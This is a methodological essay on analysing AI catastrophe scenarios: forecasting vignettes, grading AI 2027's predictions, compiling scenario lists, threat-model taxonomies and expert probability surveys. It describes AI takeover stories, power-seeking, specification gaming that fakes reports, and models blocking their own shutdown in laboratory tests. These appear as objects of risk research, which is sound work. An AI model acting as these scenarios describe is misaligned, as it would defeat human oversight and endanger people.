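Kokotajlo had used much the same method in *What 2026 looks like*, a post he wrote for the 2021 vignettes workshop. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He argues that most stories are "written backwards" from an ending the author has already chosen. Working forwards makes it harder to add a step just to make the plot work.

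Dates matter most for checking a scenario later. A prediction that AI will be used for hacking can be proven wrong only if it has a deadline, such as the end of 2025. Dates also expose conflicts within a scenario, for example if a company needs a data centre in March that would take two years to build.

Scenarios are easier to criticize when they name their actors, because named actors have interests and limits. Nobody can object to a story that says only that "society fails to respond". If the US president, the company's board and the Chinese government all fail to respond, a reader who knows any of them can ask why. The best comments at the vignettes workshop were of this type. Such comments sometimes reveal safeguards that the author forgot.

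Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas a scenario forecast is at least an attempt to predict what will happen. Shahar Avin, who chaired a session in Arizona, writes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but that scenarios can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language for discussing them.

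Detail can also mislead readers. Kokotajlo admits that he "had to make a bunch of stuff up" to fill in his story, and readers may take invented details as a sign that the author knows more than he does. Vivid detail can make an event seem more likely than it is.

### Why there are so few, and why they get vague at the end

A forum user asked Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, why so few people had written concrete stories about AI catastrophes. He guessed that people prefer vaguer stories, which might still describe reality, because anything concrete is almost certainly wrong. He also suggested that it isn't clear what anyone would do with a finished story. Another of his guesses was that writing one takes a long time and someone with the right background will still spot an obvious mistake, which is demoralising, especially if others use the mistake to dismiss the whole view.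 Finally, he suggested that many people interested in the far future expect AI to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman very quickly, which leaves less to describe.

Christiano's first reason is true but weaker than it seems. The next real fire will almost certainly not start in the room a fire drill assumes, but the drill can still reveal a locked exit. His worry about mistakes is harder to answer, because authors risk their reputations if they are wrong, while readers get most of the benefit. His own stories of AI disaster have the same problem to some degree. Kokotajlo praises them as close to what he wants, but notes that they lack dates, durations and numbers.

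Another complaint is that even long stories become vague when people start to die. They describe in detail how AI becomes superintelligent, then cover the end of humanity in a few lines. In *AI 2027*, biological weapons kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. In Gwern's story, the world's remaining nuclear missiles launch. In Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, automated companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. The philosophers Dubber and Lazar (2025) object that arguments about loss of control tend to show that a catastrophe is conceivable without giving guidance on what to do about it.

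When critics ask how exactly an AI would win, defenders usually reply with an analogy to chess. Nobody can predict which moves Magnus Carlsen will use to beat an amateur, but everyone can predict that he will win. The analogy works if AI is that much stronger than people and has comparable resources. But Carlsen starts with the same pieces as his opponent, while an AI in a data centre starts without farms, factories or soldiers. Critics usually doubt that the AI would get these, and the analogy assumes that it would.

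Another reply is that the missing steps don't matter much, because the remedy for all of them is either to make sure that AI shares human goals or not to build it. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to build a superintelligence, but it doesn't help a health ministry decide how much to spend on detecting new diseases. Some writers also leave out the details because they think publishing them would be dangerous.

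For risk analysis, I think the critics have the stronger argument, though they don't need every detail. In three of the stories above, the AI kills people by means that already exist or that governments already worry about. An analyst can study how hard each would be to use on a global scale, and which defences would help, without knowing why the AI would want to use it.

### How the 2017 scenarios look in late 2026

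The Arizona scenarios had to take place between 2022 and 2042, and nearly a quarter of that period has passed. The table compares each scenario with the closest real development.

| Area | What the 2017 booklet describes | Nearest development by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | AI makes manipulation faster, larger and harder to detect | In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved US share prices |
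| Information | Convincing fake text, voices and video leave people without a shared reality | The fakes exist, but there is no agreed measure of a shared reality |
| War | A false signal and automated responses start a large war | No known war has started this way |
| Cyberattacks | Programs that act alone, hide and spread, in under 15 years | AI agents carry out much of the work in some attacks, with people directing them |
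| Resources | A program takes over a company's computers and blocks its own shutdown | Models have sometimes blocked their own shutdown in laboratory tests |
| Society | An AI health adviser reshapes medicine by 2030 and steers people's behaviour by 2040 | Software listens to consultations and drafts doctors' notes |

Some of the booklet's predictions about AI abilities were too cautious. The booklet said that by 2030 anyone would probably be able to produce a four-paragraph email that reads as if a close friend wrote it. Chatbots could do this by 2023 if the user supplied a few of the friend's messages.

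The cyber scenario has come closest to what has happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI, Claude, against about thirty organisations, and that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks, much as the red team in Arizona had expected, and Anthropic noticed the activity, as the blue team had hoped. But people still chose the targets, and nothing escaped onto the internet to run there on its own.

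The war scenario has not happened. The RAND researchers were reassured by safeguards in nuclear command systems, but the 2017 booklet argued that such safeguards were unlikely to last because the pressure to respond quickly would push people out of decisions. That pressure could still grow.

Most of the disasters in the scenarios have not happened, although the abilities appeared on time or early. This may be partly because a harmful ability needs someone willing to use it and a target that fails to adapt. But the comparison also favors the 2017 participants, because I searched for the closest event after the fact. The market entry is so general that almost any trading scandal involving AI would fit it, while the scheduling story is so specific that only a near-copy would count.

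### Gradings of Kokotajlo's 2021 story

Scott Alexander rates Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 looks like* very highly in *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo published it more than a year before ChatGPT, when AI could barely add single-digit numbers. Alexander writes that someone who missed the publication date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. He also notes that the scenario placed American restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024, when they actually came in 2022. AI learned to play the negotiation game Diplomacy well about three years earlier than predicted, and the expected wave of AI propaganda did not appear.

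That is an impressive record for a five-year forecast in a fast-changing field. But Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, and he did not score the predictions one by one. He was also writing in April 2025, so he could not assess the story's last year and a half. The wrong prediction about propaganda deserves more weight than the dates, since it concerns a harm and most of the correct predictions concern technology. An *AI 2027* author has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than people feared, which also counts against the 2017 information scenario.

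### Gradings of *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's detailed review of its own scenario, estimates that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, events would take about 1.5 times as long. In *AI 2027*, the run from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

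The individual results vary a lot.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue at the end-of-2025 pace | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

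The bug-fixing prediction was less accurate than it looks. The best score was already 72% at the time of the prediction, so AI gained 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

The 65% also depends on how the graders averaged the results. The project averaged them by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The graders prefer the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and would otherwise dominate the grade, which seems a fair reason.

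Another example is the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the authors' original model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as their published graph showed, because the graph contained an error. Anyone who relied on the graph in 2025 therefore had a less accurate forecast than the model's.

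Descriptive predictions leave more room for lenient grading. The project grades as correct its prediction that companies would train models to follow a written specification, but concedes that this was already true at publication. One reader asked how the project could grade the size of the leading company's lead without naming the company, and pointed out that its prediction of frequent model updates never defined "frequently".

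Outsiders have also compared AI 2027 with events. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written six months after the scenario was published, found that an AI system had exceeded its August projection for a test of computer use, but not until October. The author first confused two versions of the test and then argued that they were interchangeable. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) followed 53 predictions and, in April 2026, rated 14 confirmed, three ahead of schedule, ten on track, four behind, 13 "emerging" and nine not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of the total, or 61% if the untestable predictions are excluded. None of the six labels means "wrong", so an overdue prediction can stay "behind" indefinitely without being counted as a failure.

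In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander predicted that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism. Graders could reach different verdicts on this prediction depending on whom they think he meant by "people". In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, which seems to support the prediction. However, the AI Futures Project noted in its own grading that OpenAI and Anthropic had already raised their official warning levels for biological risks. The AI leaders who talk to Axios in private fear a pathogen most.

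Readers also tend to judge the scenario by the year in its title. One author has explained that he updated his forecast before the story came out. After the update, he still considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median, the year by which he thought the chance was 50%, was later. The team therefore considered moving the story back by about a year, but decided that this would take too much work and change little. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, he will have been wrong about the year he considered most likely, though by the time of publication he thought a later date more likely than not.

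### What misses and matches can prove

A worst-case scenario becomes less likely as its forecast period passes without it happening, but often only slightly. Suppose an analyst in 2017 gave one of the Arizona scenarios a 20% chance of happening between 2022 and 2042, equally likely in any year. By December 2026, 24% of that period has passed. The chance that the scenario would not have happened by then was 1 − 0.20 × 0.24, or about 95%. The chance that it happens in the time left is now 0.20 × 0.76 ÷ 0.952, or about 16%, which is still high enough to justify watching for it.

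The calculation also holds only if nobody acted on the warning, but the blue teams met to prevent the scenarios. If a bank improved its defences because of such a workshop and nothing happened, the scenario may still have been accurate about the danger in 2017. However, an author can always claim that the warning worked. To make that claim credible, the author has to show which safeguard changed and how it would have stopped the events in the story.

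When one part of a scenario comes true, the whole scenario may become only slightly more likely. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have, its overall probability is about 11% (0.8^10). Once the first step happens, that rises to only 13%, because nine uncertain steps remain. A match is stronger evidence if rival views ruled it out. But people who regard AI as a normal technology also expected companies to make a lot of money selling AI agents, so OpenAI's revenue is only weak evidence for Kokotajlo's view over theirs.

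*AI 2027* is the clearest example of this, because its two endings share the same history until OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their AI is working against them. In one ending the company carries on and almost everyone dies, and in the other it slows down and humanity survives. Even if every prediction up to that point came true on the right day, they would fit both endings equally well.

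## Turning many separate answers into one list of scenarios

A set of risk triplets has one row per scenario, but answers from surveys, workshops and forums don't come sorted that way. Several answers may describe the same event in different words, one person may name a cause where another names an outcome, and a long story may contain two or three separate disasters. Whoever compiles the list has to decide which answers to combine and which to split, and these decisions affect which danger looks most common.

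### Six answers, two lists

Take six invented answers to the question of how AI could go most badly wrong.

| | Answer | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills most of humanity | People misuse AI | Most people die |
| 2 | "Bioterrorists with a chatbot" | People misuse AI | Most people die (assumed) |
| 3 | A general uses AI-run police and drones to rule the world permanently | People misuse AI | People survive but lose control for good |
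| 4 | An AI system escapes its developers and releases a virus that kills most of humanity | AI pursues its own goals | Most people die |
| 5 | AI systems take over governments and keep people alive but powerless | AI pursues its own goals | People survive but lose control for good |
| 6 | A software fault makes a warning system report a missile attack, and nuclear war follows | Accident | Most people die |

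The compiler first removes duplicates. Answers 1 and 2 seem to describe the same scenario, so they share a row. The compiler should still record that two people named it, because such counts help estimate how many scenarios nobody named.

Next, the compiler separates causes from outcomes, as in the two right-hand columns. Answer 2 names only a cause, so the compiler must ask the respondent for the outcome or guess it.

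The compiler then chooses a feature to divide the list by. Sorting by cause gives three entries: misuse (three answers), AI with its own goals (two), and accidents (one). Sorting by outcome gives two: mass death (four answers) and permanent loss of control (two). A journalist could truthfully report either that half of these experts fear misuse or that two-thirds fear mass death.

The right feature to sort by depends on who will use the list. An AI company deciding who may use its models needs a list sorted by cause, because checks on customers could stop both the terrorists and the general. A health ministry needs one sorted by the means of killing, because a vaccine works no matter who released the virus. That would put answers 1 and 4 together, but neither list so far does this, because one separates the two viruses and the other groups them with a nuclear war.

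Anyone compiling a list must also decide how detailed to make it. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* has only four entries: AI agents with bad goals take control, AI empowers people with bad goals, new AI abilities cause destruction nobody wanted, and AI intensifies destructive competition. The first covers fast and slow takeovers, by any kind of agent and any route. An entry that broad is fine for comparing arguments but too coarse for choosing safeguards, because a legislature could respond to a takeover that takes ten years but not to one that takes a week. A sensible rule is to split an entry when its parts need different safeguards.

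Finally, the compiler checks for overlap by testing new cases against the list. For example, if a terrorist deliberately releases an AI system that then pursues its own goals, the case fits two of the three causes. The compiler then has to redraw the categories or decide which one takes priority. Otherwise, an analyst who adds up the probabilities will count some events twice.

### Sorting lists that already exist

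Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, followed similar steps on a much larger scale, but collected published classifications of AI risks instead of asking people directly. A search of 17,288 records produced 43 suitable documents, and experts later suggested 31 more. The team copied 1,725 risks from these 74 documents, keeping the original wording where possible. The number of different dangers is smaller, because many documents list the same risks and the team counted both broad categories and their subcategories.

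To sort the entries, the team used best-fit framework synthesis. They tried to place the risks in an existing classification, changed the categories to accommodate those that didn't fit, and tried again. They started with Laura Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 classification of risks from language models, which had six areas but no good place for AI system failures, attacks on AI systems or races between developers. After several revisions, the team had seven domains divided into 24 subdomains.

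Adapting existing categories is faster than building them from nothing, but the result keeps much of the original's outlook. Six of the seven final domains closely match Weidinger's six areas. AI that pursues its own goals, the subject of most takeover stories, is one of the 24 subdomains, which groups an AI that cheats on a task with one that disempowers humanity.

Slattery and colleagues found that some documents classified risks by how they arise and others by the harm they do, and that no single scheme suited both. They therefore built a second classification for causes. It records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the result is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. Each of these three questions also has an "other" option, which gives 27 possible combinations. In the documents, AI systems were the cause of 42% of the risks that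 the team could classify, and people were the cause of 38%. Only 13% of the risks arose before release.

The 24 subdomains still mix causes with harms. "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" are mainly reasons why other things go wrong. If a company rushes out an unsafe model, regulators fail to notice, and a criminal uses it to build a weapon, the story fits at least three subdomains. The team put each risk into the single most relevant subdomain, so each is counted once, but the categories still overlap. Saeri and colleagues, who used the same 24 in their Delphi study, acknowledge that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". An analyst can't add the probabilities of those two subdomains, because such cases would be counted twice.

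One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. As with the hand coding in the UCL survey, nobody has tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way. The repository is still valuable as a checklist, because anyone who relied on a single published list would probably miss most of its 24 subdomains. The average document covers only eight, and none covers more than 20. Only two documents mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7% mention risks from interactions between AI systems.

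### Comparing threat models part by part

Written threat models describe enough steps to be compared in more detail. In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reviewed ten of them. Their paper, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, sorts the models by the technical fault that gives an AI system the wrong goal and by the path from that goal to an existential catastrophe.

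One fault is specification gaming, in which the training feedback rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, a system rewarded for profitable-looking reports may learn to fake them. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is good but the system learns a different goal that happens to fit the training examples and competently pursues it in new situations. On one path to catastrophe, an AI system seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. On the other, many AI systems that society depends on interact in harmful ways, and people can't easily stop them.

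| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both faults | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI seeks power | 1 threat model | 5 | 2 |
| Many AI systems interact | 2 | None | None |

DeepMind takes the group of five as a sign that researchers agree more than their disputes suggest. The empty cells show where a threat model may be missing. However, the review covered only the most popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical, so an empty cell doesn't mean nobody has described such a case.

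The numbers also depend on judgement calls, which the companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, describes. The reviewers were unsure where to place Nate Soares's threat model. They also thought Ajeya Cotra's might already cover Richard Ngo's, and merging the two would reduce the group from five to four.

The reviewers' treatment of a story by Paul Christiano had a larger effect. In the story, AI systems pursue easily measured targets until human values no longer shape society. Christiano's later comments suggest that he imagined these systems seeking power. The reviewers analysed the story without power-seeking, partly because many readers understand it that way and partly because that version differed most from the other stories. If they had classified it as Christiano seems to have intended, it would move to the top row, leaving only Andrew Critch's story of automated companies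 in the bottom row. Someone compiling a list may reasonably keep the version without power-seeking as a separate scenario, but shouldn't count it as Christiano's opinion.

Other features divide the same stories differently. Seven well-known takeover stories, including Critch's and Christiano's, differ in how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. The systems' goals also help to predict how each story unfolds. Christiano's systems pursue targets fairly close to what people want, such as fewer reported crimes, so the world looks good for a long time and some people may survive. Critch's companies maximise production, which conflicts with human needs sooner, so people would have less time to act but would probably see more small accidents that could serve as warnings.

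Some distinctions between scenarios matter only to certain users. If a single AI system suddenly became superintelligent, it might make little practical difference which training fault gave it the wrong goal. Engineers who want to prevent the fault need to know, but a government preparing for a takeover probably doesn't.

### Building scenarios from combinations

General morphological analysis can generate scenarios that nobody has written down. The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it for problems with many parts that are hard to measure. An analyst lists the dimensions of the problem and a few possible conditions for each, then considers every combination of one condition from each dimension.

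Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 dimensions, including how fast AI improves, who develops it and how strong international governance is. Their calculation has four dimensions with four conditions each and ten with three:

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations

Someone who spent a minute on each combination would need almost 29 years without a break. The total is so large because it is multiplied by the number of conditions in each dimension. The paper's text lists 47 conditions, but its calculation includes only 46. Adding the missing condition to a dimension that has three would create about five million more combinations.

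The usual way to reduce the number of combinations is to judge pairs of conditions instead of whole combinations. The 46 conditions form 981 pairs across different dimensions, few enough for a group of experts to work through. If the experts decide that two conditions can't occur together, they can discard every combination that contains both. When the two conditions come from dimensions with three conditions each, rejecting that one pair removes a ninth of the total, or nearly 1.7 million combinations.

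Kilian and colleagues combined this check with ratings from a survey. The call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, explains that people would rate individual elements of scenarios, not whole scenarios, in the hope of finding unexplored combinations. The team received 79 responses about likelihood and 42 about impact. They removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, averaged the two conditions' scores in each remaining pair, and used an algorithm to group 1,120 pairs by how similar their scores were. They settled on four groups and wrote a scenario for each. In the most damaging, "Emergence", AI abilities leap ahead in an Asian country during an arms race. This scenario was somewhat unlikely, based on the experts' scores.

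These scores can't serve as probabilities. One pair combines human-level AI (likelihood 0.51) with a competitive race to develop it (0.55), for an average of 0.53. But the probability of both happening is at most 0.51, the probability of the less likely one, and would be 0.28 if they were independent. Respondents' scores for when advanced AI will arrive also add up to 151% across three mutually exclusive periods. The scores are better understood as ratings of how plausible each condition seems. The grouping has a similar weakness, because two pairs can have similar scores without belonging to the same course of events.

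In a stricter method, cross-impact balance analysis, analysts rate how strongly each condition promotes or hinders the others. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) applies it to the state of the world in 2040, with 11 dimensions and 4.05 million possible combinations. The method keeps only the very few combinations whose conditions support one another well enough to last. This suits a study of stable futures, but in AI risk analysis it could discard combinations that matter, since a catastrophe may begin in a situation that lasts only a few weeks.

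Even 15 million combinations can miss a scenario, because the method only recombines what the analysts put in. None of Kilian's 14 dimensions concerns biology, so the killer pathogen that AI leaders mention to Axios can appear only as an unnamed example of misuse.

### Estimating how many scenarios are missing

Interviewers often stop when they reach saturation, the point at which further interviews bring few or no new themes. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* suggests that how often or how early people mention a theme may be a better guide, because researchers usually want the most important ideas rather than all of them. That makes sense for a study of what people believe, but a risk analyst may care most about a scenario that only one person mentioned.

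Stopping rules can also fail without anyone noticing. Slattery and colleagues used software to put the most promising documents first, and one of their rules allowed them to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row. By then they had found only three of the four papers they considered essential. The fourth was several thousand records further down. When they switched to a different ranking model, it appeared within the first two records. They could spot the gap because they already knew the paper existed, but this kind of check can't reveal a scenario that no one has thought of.

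Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. Common species reveal almost nothing about what the sample missed, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains, while rare ones carry nearly all the information. The ecologist Anne Chao's estimator, Chao1, therefore uses only the number of species seen once (f₁) and twice (f₂) to estimate how many are missing:

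estimated total = number seen + f₁² / (2·f₂)

In a hypothetical survey, experts name 12 different scenarios. Six come up once, three come up twice and the rest come up more often. The estimated number of scenarios that no one named is 6² / (2 × 3) = 6, so the estimated total is 18.

The formula is exact in a simple case. Suppose experts are equally likely to name any scenario, and each scenario comes up λ times on average. Under a standard model of random counts, the expected numbers of scenarios named never, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second term and dividing by twice the third gives λ²/λ², or 1, which matches the first term. In practice, some scenarios come to mind far more easily than others, and the formula then underestimates how many were never named. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* notes that Chao proved the result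 is a lower bound for large samples. Scholars have also used the formula to estimate the number of lost medieval texts, and *Saved in translation?* defends it because a reliable minimum is better than an inaccurate best guess.

For AI scenarios, even the minimum may be too low, because the formula assumes that experts answer independently, but many of them read the same few authors. Health researchers face the same problem when they estimate hidden populations. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* warns that if being counted once makes people more likely to be counted again, the estimate of those never counted will be too low.

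Suppose two of the three scenarios named twice in the invented survey came up twice only because both experts had read the same essay. If the compiler counts each of these as named once, f₁ rises to 8 and f₂ falls to 1. The estimated number of missing scenarios then rises from 6 to 32, and the estimated total from 18 to 44.

The estimate also depends on how finely the compiler sorts the answers. If the compiler splits one of the twice-named scenarios into two slightly different ones, the list has 13 scenarios, eight named once and two named twice, and the estimate becomes 29. With so few answers, a compiler should report how the estimate changes under different ways of sorting. No such formula can account for a scenario that none of the experts could have thought of, so the list still needs a row for "other scenarios".

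### What disappears when answers become a list

Compilation also removes things that people did mention. Unusual scenarios lose the most detail, because the compiler has to fit them into categories made for common ones. In the repository, the AI Impacts story about ideologies that overwhelm science would probably go under "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", next to ordinary fake news. The entry would leave out the decline of chip-making, which makes the story unusual. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents about a single category of risk, although specialists may describe the most detailed scenarios in such documents.

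A list that gives each scenario its own row leaves out interactions between scenarios. For example, an engineered virus might kill one million people if the public followed medical advice, but ten million if AI-generated falsehoods had destroyed trust in doctors. A list with separate rows for the virus and misinformation could record one million deaths for the virus and none for misinformation. The compiler could add a row for the combination, but the repository's 24 subdomains form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database doesn't capture interactions.

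Slow accumulations of harm are even harder to list. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event. In the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions weaken society over a long period until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions could include misinformation, loss of privacy, unfair automated decisions and economic instability, which people usually treat as social or ethical problems rather than existential risks.

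Some definitions exclude this second path. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, not for a combination of events that is bad in sum. A compiler who follows Ord would have no row for a gradual collapse. Even a compiler with a broader definition could miss it by giving each disruption its own row with modest damage and attributing the collapse to the final shock. An analyst would then spend money on preventing that shock, even though a healthier society might have survived it.

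This is a good reason to include at least one accumulative scenario, but not yet a reason to consider it likely. The hypothesis requires harm to build up faster than people can repair it, even as societies pass laws and learn to distrust fake videos. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the critical thresholds to other work. Until someone proposes a measurable threshold, an analyst can't tell whether a society is approaching collapse or recovering between shocks.

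## Asking experts to divide probability among given scenarios

One way to assign probabilities to a list of scenarios is to show experts the list, tell them to assume that AI has caused an existential catastrophe, and ask how likely each scenario is to have been the cause. Experts can answer this question even if they disagree greatly about whether a catastrophe will happen, but their answers are easy to combine wrongly.

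### The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers

The earliest detailed example dates from August 2020, when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online questionnaire to 135 people working on AI safety or governance, and 75 (56%) answered. They published a short version of the results in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. The answers predate ChatGPT, so they don't show what researchers believe now.

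The team wanted to know which scenarios experts found most plausible. Most discussion had focused on a single superintelligent system, while newer scenarios appeared mainly in blog posts that few people had examined closely. The team chose the five most prominent scenarios and added a catch-all option.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
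| Influence-seeking | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future |
| Easily measured goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence (unless one of the scenarios above also occurs) |
| War | Humans fight a war that would not have caused an existential catastrophe without developments in AI |
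| Misuse | One or more actors deliberately misuse AI (excluding wars that AI made possible) |
| Other | Anything else |

The exclusions in brackets prevent some double counting. If AI systems that pursue easily measured goals also seize power, the case counts only as influence-seeking. The scenarios differ in severity, so an analyst can't assume the same damage figure for every row. Influence-seeking ends in extinction or a total loss of influence, while the scenario about easily measured goals requires only a partial loss.

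The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Individual answers varied far more than the medians. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, was 15 to 31 percentage points wide, depending on the scenario. For superintelligence, it ran from 5% to 20%. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

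Respondents also rated their confidence from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about the odds of a fair die). The median rating was 2, even though the team had asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

### How similar medians hide disagreement

Hardly any researchers considered the five named scenarios about equally likely, though someone who saw only the medians might think so. An even split across the six options would give each about 17%, but 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios 10% or less.

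Five imaginary experts show how strong opinions can produce identical medians. Each gives one scenario 60% and the other four 10%.

| | A | B | C | D | E | A, B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Expert 3 | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Expert 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
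| Expert 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Mean | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

To measure how much respondents disagreed, Clarke and colleagues calculated the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between individual answers and the mean. They compared it with complete polarisation, in which six equal camps each give 100% to a different option. The mean for every option would then be about 17%. One camp would be 83 points above it and the other five would be 17 points below it, so the average distance would be about 28 points. The actual figures were between 9 and 18 points, with 13 for superintelligence, or roughly a third to two-thirds of the figure for complete polarisation.

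That benchmark depends on the mean. If a share *m* of respondents give an option 100% and everyone else gives it 0%, the mean absolute deviation is 2*m*(1 − *m*). This gives 28 points for a mean of one-sixth, but 37.5 points for "other", which had a mean of 25%. The same deviation therefore indicates less polarisation about "other" than about a named scenario.

Some of the disagreement was related to people's jobs. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which describes the unpublished full paper, reports that people in policy were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, while those in technical work were somewhat more concerned about AI systems with the wrong goals. The difference was roughly 15% versus 10%, as far as he could tell from the graphs. That is small compared with the overall spread, so most of the disagreement must have been between people in the same field.

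### Why the medians don't add up

The six medians from the 2020 survey add up to between 72.5% and 80%, although one of the six options must have occurred. The respondents didn't necessarily make a mistake. In the imaginary panel, every expert's answers add up to 100%, but the five medians add up to only 50%, because each expert's high answer is in a different column and a median doesn't depend on how far the high answers are from the middle.

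Means don't have this problem, because they add up to 100% if everyone fills in every row and each person's answers add up to 100%. In the 2020 survey, the means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other", for a total between 103% and 112%. Rounding could explain a small excess. A larger one could arise because people skipped scenarios they hadn't thought about, so the means for different rows came from different people.

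Adding medians also gives the wrong answer for groups of scenarios. Three of the five named scenarios involve misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The medians for these three add up to at most 37.5%. Clarke and colleagues instead added up each respondent's answers for the three, took the median of those totals, and got 50%.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a later report written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, makes this mistake. It adds the medians for war, misuse and "other" and concludes that these scenarios cover about 40% of the probability. But if the typical respondent gave misaligned AI 50%, and the answers added up to 100%, the other 50% went to war, misuse and "other". The share is even higher when calculated from the means, at 55% to 61%. The correct figure would have strengthened Martin's argument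 that these scenarios deserve more attention.

It is safer to do the arithmetic for each expert first and average afterwards, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Its panel of AI experts estimated the chance that more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period, both from any cause and from AI. The institute divided each expert's estimate for AI by their estimate for any cause, then took the median. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the typical expert attributes 67% of the risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% if progress is slow. In the rapid case, dividing the median estimate for AI (10%) by the median for any cause (15%) also gives 67%, but the two methods won't always agree.

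Medians are popular because a few extreme answers barely affect them. With 75 respondents, though, one person answering 70% instead of 10% raises the mean by only 0.8 points. The means in the 2020 survey were around five points above the medians, and it would take about six such people per scenario to produce that gap. The high answers were therefore a real minority opinion, and an analyst who uses the median discards it.

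For a risk table whose rows must add up to 100%, I would use the means. An analyst who only has medians can divide each median by the sum of the medians. This gives "other" a probability of 25% to 28%, close to its mean of 25%.

### From a conditional probability to an overall one

All of these percentages are conditional on an existential catastrophe having happened. To find the probability that a scenario occurs, an analyst has to multiply its percentage by the overall probability of a catastrophe. For example, if that probability were 8% (an invented figure), a named scenario with a conditional probability of 15% would have an overall probability of 1.2%, and "other", at 25%, would have 2%.

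The result depends heavily on the overall figure. According to Alexander, the respondents' estimates of it had a median of about 10% but ranged from 0.1% to 100%. For the respondent who gave 0.1%, a scenario with a conditional probability of 70% has an overall chance of only 0.07%.

For a group, multiplying one average by another can be badly wrong. Take two imaginary experts who are asked about AI takeover.

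| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance it is a takeover, given a catastrophe | Chance of a takeover catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Expert 2 | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Average | 11% | 45% | 8.1% |

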